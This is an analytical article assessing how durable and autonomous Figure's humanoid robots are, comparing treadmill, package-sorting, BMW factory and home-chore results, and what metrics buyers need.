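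Humanoid robots have improved quickly over a medium distance at the Beijing half marathon. In 2025, only 6 of the 21 robots finished, according to *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026). *A five-and-a-half-foot robot named "Lightning"* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Honor's Lightning won a year later in a little over 50 minutes, faster than the human world record.

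Katie Byl, an engineer at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Krywko that the humanoids recently racing in China needed several battery changes from a support team jogging alongside, which she compared to a "mobile pit crew". Byl didn't single out Lightning, which ran at 25 km/h, too fast for a jogging crew to keep up. Segura, in a marketing article for Mastercard, describes people operating the robots, which ran in separate lanes from the human competitors. It is unclear how much of that applied to the winner.

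The table puts these results next to the treadmill walk.

| Robot | Distance | Time | Average speed | Power | Known human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger, 2011 | 65.2 km | 30 h 49 min | 2.1 km/h | One charge | Nobody touched it |
| Raibo2, 2024 | 42.2 km | 4 h 20 min | 9.7 km/h | One charge | Remote steering |
| AgiBot A2, 2025 | 106.3 km | 56 h 8 min | 1.9 km/h | Several battery changes | Battery changes |
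| Lightning, 2026 | 21.1 km | 50 min 26 s | 25 km/h | Probably battery changes | Support team likely, steering unclear |
| Figure 03, 2026 | 679 km | 13 days | 2.2 km/h | Cable | Undisclosed |

### Has a humanoid walked farther?

Guinness still listed the A2 as the record holder in April 2026, and no humanoid seems to have made the news since then for a longer walk off a treadmill. The Unitree G1 that Ngo describes walking in Xinjiang would have needed steps of 0.82 m to match the A2's distance in about 130,000 steps, which is implausible for a robot about 1.3 m tall.

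Figure 03's treadmill total is more than six times the distance the A2 walked. But the A2's Guinness record is for the longest journey, and Figure 03 walked in place. The A2 also had to carry its own power, while Figure 03 drew power from an electrical outlet.

Hobart, Mazumdar and colleagues report in *Achieving Versatile Energy Efficiency With the WANDERER Biped Robot* that their humanoid walked 2.8 km on a treadmill in just over four hours. The Figure 03 covered 200 times that distance in its first nine days, but the tests had different aims. Hobart and colleagues wanted to show how little energy a walking robot could use.

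Figure could measure its own robot's range in an afternoon by unplugging the cable and letting it walk until the battery ran out.

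## Useful work without human help

Figure 03 walked 679 km on a treadmill but did no other work. Buyers want a robot that can do useful tasks, preferably without someone standing beside it.

### Three meanings of continuous operation

Robot makers use "continuous operation" and similar phrases for three different achievements: one robot moving without a stop, a group of robots keeping a task going by taking turns, and robots doing a task to a set standard for a long time without human intervention.

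When robots take turns, continuous work can hide frequent breakdowns. Suppose three robots share a job that needs only one of them at a time, and each is out of order 10% of the time. If their breakdowns are unrelated, all three are out of order at once only 0.1% of the time, so the work almost never stops. But 27% of the time, at least one robot is out of order and somebody has to fix it.

A robot can also run for weeks without an intervention and do the job badly, provided nobody steps in to correct its mistakes.

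The treadmill walk can show only that one robot kept moving, and only if Figure confirms that it used a single robot that didn't stop. The robot had no task, so there was no standard for it to meet. A log of human interventions would still be useful, but an empty log from a level treadmill would be weaker evidence that the robot can work without help than one from a factory, where parts slip and bins arrive in the wrong place.

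### Eight days of sorting packages

Figure's best-known test of sustained work began after Scott Walter, a veteran of industrial automation, publicly challenged the company to show its robots working for eight hours. Figure started a livestream on 13 May 2026, according to Glitchwire.

A Figure 03 stood at a conveyor belt, found the barcode on each package, and put the package down with the barcode facing the belt. Other robots waited on wireless chargers behind it. When the working robot's battery ran low, it signaled for a replacement and walked off to charge.

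Nothing broke on the first day, so Figure let the robots continue. Heise reports that they stopped after 200 hours and 249,560 packages, or about one package every 2.9 seconds. Adcock said there had been no failures.

The pace hardly changed over the eight days. Jungco (2026), in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, reports almost 50,000 packages after nearly 40 hours, or about 2.9 seconds per package. The Rundown Robotics reports more than 140,000 after 110 hours, or about 2.8 seconds per package. The treadmill robot's average speed, by contrast, fell by more than half after day nine. The sorting robots' steady average also makes long stoppages unlikely.

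Sources disagree on how many robots did the work. heise counts three, which viewers named Bob, Jim and Rose. Jungco counts four, and The Rundown Robotics lists five names. Viewers may have given one robot two names, or Figure may have brought in extra machines. Each robot would have worked about 67 hours on average if there were three, or about 40 if there were five. Both are far less than the 312 hours of the treadmill walk, so the livestream is better evidence about keeping a task going than about how long one robot lasts.

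The length of a shift is uncertain too. Adcock spoke of four-hour battery cycles. But Alan, a hobby roboticist, wrote in *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)* on the first day that Figure was swapping the robots every hour, and suggested that they needed to recharge and cool down. The battery is unlikely to be the reason, because draining it in an hour would take 2.3 kW, five times the average implied by Figure's claimed running time. Heat or caution would explain hourly swaps better. Figure may have lengthened the shifts later.

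### What counted as a failure

The robots made many mistakes. Alan saw boxes with the label facing sideways and a soft package falling off the conveyor. heise also mentions a package on the floor and others badly placed on the belt. Adcock's claim of "no failures" is consistent with these mistakes if he meant that the hardware didn't fail and the line kept running.

It also leaves out resets. Adcock said a stuck robot resets itself automatically, and that viewers would occasionally see this happen. A robot with a fault could walk off for maintenance while another took its place. These are good features because the work continues without immediate human help. But some of those resets would probably count as failures under the Shanghai draft standard for humanoid reliability.

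Figure didn't publish an error rate. The closest thing to one is a goal that Adcock mentioned about 50 hours into the run. *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, reports that the company was aiming for a 90% success rate when packages flip for barcode scanning, which suggests that the robots hadn't reached that rate.

If the goal covers every package, a robot that met it would still get 125 an hour wrong, or one every 29 seconds. The overall error rate would be lower if the goal covers only packages that arrive with the barcode facing up and need turning over.

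Mistakes also had little consequence in this test. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, which summarizes a Business Insider report, quotes the investor Jesse Coors-Blankenship as saying that the conveyor was a large loop and the same packages kept coming around. The total of 249,560 therefore counts handlings, many of them repeats. A package the robot misplaced would come back, and no customer was waiting for it. Coors-Blankenship saw the exercise as a test of reliability, not of how fast a busy warehouse could run.

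Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University, was impressed that the robots ran for so long. But she said they still looked more like a "science project" than machines ready for a logistics center, because they made visible errors and did only one small part of the sorting process.

"Congratulations. We did that two years ago," said Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of the rival company Agility Robotics, whose Digit robots have worked for customers such as Amazon and GXO. Hurst has an interest in saying so, but working in a customer's warehouse is harder than handling a loop of familiar packages.

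Figure also had one of its interns compete against a Figure 03 at sorting packages for ten hours. The intern sorted 12,924 and the robot 12,732, or 98.5% of the intern's total. Adcock said a human would never win again. The robot's battery lasts about four hours, so several robots presumably took turns, unless Figure found another way to power it. The comparison measured speed, and a fair one would also count how many packages each side put down correctly.

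### Were people controlling the robots?

Many viewers doubted that the robots were working without human help. If a person was controlling each robot remotely, which is called teleoperation, then the livestream didn't show robots saving labor, because a customer would still need one operator per robot.

The suspicion of remote control arose because some robots paused, raised a hand or touched their heads. A person controlling a robot through a virtual-reality headset might reach up to adjust the headset, and the robot would copy the movement.

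Adcock denied this in a Bloomberg Television interview on 15 May, saying, "There's absolutely no teleoperation into this." He said the robot raises its left hand to keep it out of the way when turning left to grab packages, and that viewers would see this every time. He added that Figure's Helix 02 software was running entirely on board, with no remote human involvement.

His explanation is plausible, and viewers could check part of it against the footage. If the hand goes up at nearly every left turn, the movement probably comes from the neural network, since nobody adjusts a headset that regularly. Human-looking gestures are also weak evidence of an operator because Figure trains its movement software on recordings of people, so its robots can pick up useless movements along with useful ones.

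The pauses are harder to interpret. A robot might pause because it is resetting itself, as Adcock said, or because a person is taking over for a few seconds, and the two could look the same on video. Such occasional help would be much easier to provide than eight days of constant remote control.

TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* reports that some people doubted the stream was fully real. Alan said that in Figure's place he would have prerecorded it to avoid surprises. The dropped packages are slight evidence against that idea, since a company preparing a fake could have left them out.

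The robots probably sorted the packages autonomously, but the main evidence is Adcock's word. Figure could have strengthened that evidence by letting an outside engineer monitor the robots' network traffic. Cutting the connection might not work as a test, because the robots need to signal one another when they swap.

Figure also hasn't said who or what kept the robot on the belt during the treadmill walk. That test has attracted less suspicion, perhaps because walking in a straight line looks like something a machine can do by itself.

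### Figure 02 at BMW

The older Figure 02 worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, where it took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, a frame that holds parts in position for welding. It had two seconds to place them, to within 5 millimeters. Conventional robot arms then welded the parts together.

Figure set three targets for the job:

- The robot should complete each cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading.
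- It should load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles in each shift.
- No person should have to pause or reset it during a shift.

These are much better measures than hours or distance. Unfortunately, Figure published only the targets, as Assembly Magazine pointed out when the project ended.

The published totals allow a rough check on speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, which matches the number of cars. Over 1,250 hours, that averages one cycle every 150 seconds. At 84 seconds per cycle, the same work would have taken 700 hours.

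The robots may still have met the target, since they may have spent the other 550 hours waiting for the production line, practicing, or running while a second robot did the loading. But BMW would presumably want to know how much the robots got done in a shift, including the waiting. On average, they completed about 240 cycles in ten hours, compared with the 429 they would have completed at the target speed without a break.

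The accuracy and intervention targets are harder to meet together than separately. A 99% success rate would allow about four faulty cycles in a 429-cycle shift. If a person had to pause the robot to fix even one of them, the shift would miss the target of zero interventions. To meet both targets, the robots would have to avoid nearly all mistakes or correct them themselves.

In its closing remarks, Figure lists "every intervention logged" among the things that shaped its later work. This suggests there were some interventions and the company knows exactly how many. If there had been none, Figure would probably have advertised it.

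The work involved little walking, with about 40 steps per loading cycle. The robots took an estimated 1.2 million steps in 1,250 hours, or 960 an hour, while the treadmill robot averaged about 4,800 an hour over its 13 days. At the treadmill robot's nine-day cadence, 960 steps would take ten minutes, so the robots spent the other 50 minutes of each hour standing, reaching, lifting or waiting.

At the BMW average, a robot would need about 1,560 hours to match the treadmill total. It would also load about 112,000 parts in that time, which would wear the forearms, the weakest component in this job.

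### Fortune's report and BMW's confirmation

The BMW totals need careful reading because Adcock's early descriptions of the project went further than BMW's. In February 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had a "fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for its first commercial customer. Steve Wilson, a BMW spokesperson, told Fortune that only one Figure robot was working at the plant at a time, practicing with parts outside production hours.

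Sometime in March, the practice moved into live production, with one robot still doing the same limited chore. Adcock then posted a video with the comment "This isn't a test". The video showed one robot loading parts while a second stood idle beside it. BMW wouldn't tell Fortune whether the second robot was waiting for its turn or was there for show.

Adcock hadn't answered Fortune's questions before its article appeared in April. Afterward, he accused the article of "mischaracterizations and downright lies" and threatened to sue for defamation, according to The Mimic's *Figure AI and the $39 Billion Question*. The quoted statement doesn't identify a specific error, and no lawsuit had become public as of February 2026. Adcock also sidestepped questions about the BMW deal at a Bloomberg conference in June, according to Temkin (2025), in *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions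 onstage*.

In a 2026 announcement about its Leipzig plant, BMW Group gave the same totals for hours, parts and steps across the whole project as Figure had. It called the pilot a success and said that moving from the laboratory to production had gone faster than expected.

Fortune and BMW can both be right, because Fortune described the first months of 2025, when the robot was practicing and then beginning production work, while BMW gave totals for the whole pilot. The 1,250 hours fit this sequence. They equal 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays, in a project that Figure says lasted 11 months and BMW says lasted ten.

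BMW's confirmation is good evidence that the robots did substantial real work, though it doesn't justify Adcock's use of "fleet" or "end-to-end" in February. It is weaker evidence for the exact totals, because BMW may have taken them from Figure. BMW didn't say in its announcement how often people had to intervene.

Adcock overstated the BMW work, but the work was real and eventually became sizable. If the treadmill post follows the same pattern, the robot did walk a long way, and if the post misleads readers, it is more likely to be about stops and repairs.

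### Harder jobs for Figure 03

Figure 03's job at Spartanburg, sequencing, is more difficult. Sequencing means arranging parts in the order the assembly line will need them. As Torka explains in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, components arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot picks them out and sorts them into a trolley. The trolley goes to a collection point, and an automated vehicle takes the parts to the people assembling the cars.

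The robot has to step and reposition its body while holding a part with both hands, then fit the part into the correct slot. It also pulls a heavy metal cart. Parts may have shifted, rotated or ended up partly under other parts, so the robot can't repeat a fixed series of movements.

A treadmill walk tests few of those abilities, and it probably loads the legs much less than pulling a cart does. An error could also cause more trouble than it did on the package loop, because a part in the wrong slot may reach an assembly worker who needs a different one.

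Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) calls the work a first demonstration and gives no cycle times, success rates or intervention counts. BMW says robot development is continuing in parallel at the plant and at Figure. The sequencing work is therefore evidence of what the companies think the robot will be able to do, but not yet of how well it does it.

BMW hasn't committed to walking robots. For its first humanoid pilot in Europe, it chose AEON, from the technology company Hexagon, which has a human-like upper body and moves on wheels. On a flat factory floor, wheels avoid much of the leg wear that Figure's treadmill test was meant to reveal.

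### Chores in unfamiliar homes

Homes vary more than factories, and the robots still fail often in them. Figure tested household chores in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that it hadn't used in training. The success rate rose from 9% to 56%, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*. Figure kept the same robot and neural network design and only added training data, which it pays for, from people who record themselves doing everyday tasks.

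This is rapid progress, and testing in homes that the robot hasn't seen is the right way to measure it. The success rate rose sixfold to 56%, but the failure rate only halved, from 91% to 44%. A robot that succeeds 56% of the time has an 18% chance of completing three chores in a row, if each is equally difficult and the failures are unrelated. At 95%, which Koetsier suggests as the next milestone, it would have a 60% chance of completing ten.

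These failures are much more frequent than the breakdowns the treadmill test was meant to find. Even by a cautious estimate, the 13 trouble-free days suggest an average of at least 104 hours between hardware failures. A household robot that did one chore an hour with a 56% success rate would fail about 46 chores in that time.

For now, stronger legs would do little to make Figure 03 more useful at home. Durability will matter more as the software improves, because a robot that can do more chores will be used more and wear faster. Figure has good reason to work on both at once, since redesigning gears and bearings takes longer than updating software.

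A success rate also leaves out how serious each failure is. Folding a shirt badly and dropping a glass on the kitchen floor both count as failures, but the owner would probably mind the dropped glass more.

### What a buyer should ask for

Figure's tests each provide some useful numbers, but none provides a full set.

| | Treadmill walk | Package sorting | Figure 02 at BMW | Home trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
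| Running time | 13 days | 200 hours | 1,250 hours | Unclear |
| Robots | Apparently one | Three or more | Two | Unclear |
| Work done | None | 249,560 packages | 90,000 parts | Chores in 30 homes |
| Success rate | No task | Undisclosed (goal 90%) | Undisclosed (target over 99%) | 56% |
| Interventions | Undisclosed | None in the first 50 hours, according to Adcock | Undisclosed (target zero) | Unclear |
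| Hardware failures | Undisclosed | None, according to Adcock | "Minimal" | Unclear |

The most useful addition would be the number of interventions per hour of work and how much of a person's time each one takes. If walking over to a robot and getting it going again takes five minutes, and each robot needs this once an hour, 12 robots keep one person fully occupied. With one intervention per robot in a ten-hour shift, the same person could look after 120, though fewer in practice because some robots would get stuck at the same time.

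Remote help should count as human help too. If each robot needs a remote operator for 5% of its working time, a fleet needs at least one operator for every 20 robots, even if nobody on site ever touches them. In a home, remote help also means a stranger is sometimes looking through the robot's cameras.

Buyers would also need to know how often the robot works correctly and what happens when it makes a mistake. At 1,250 packages an hour and 90% accuracy, a person who spent three seconds fixing each error would need about six minutes an hour, which might be acceptable. On BMW's welding fixture, the same accuracy at the target speed would mean a faulty cycle every 14 minutes, and each one could hold up the line.

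Figure used at least three robots to sort packages at roughly the speed of one intern, but the robots worked around the clock. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes at least four people working 40 hours each. Using three robots for those four jobs could still be a good deal, depending on what the robots cost, how long they last, and how many people it takes to look after them.

All of these measures should be reported with their test conditions. A success rate from one conveyor with recirculating packages doesn't apply to a warehouse, and an average over 30 homes may not show that the robot never succeeds in one of the kitchens. The best test for a buyer would be to have the robot do the buyer's own work for a few weeks while the buyer's staff record the results.

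BMW agreed to try the Figure 03 after nearly a year with the Figure 02, which suggests that it saw some promise in the robots. This would be stronger evidence if we knew what BMW was paying. When Fortune looked into the deal in 2025, neither company had disclosed the financial terms, so outsiders couldn't tell whether BMW was paying for the robots' work or hosting an experiment.
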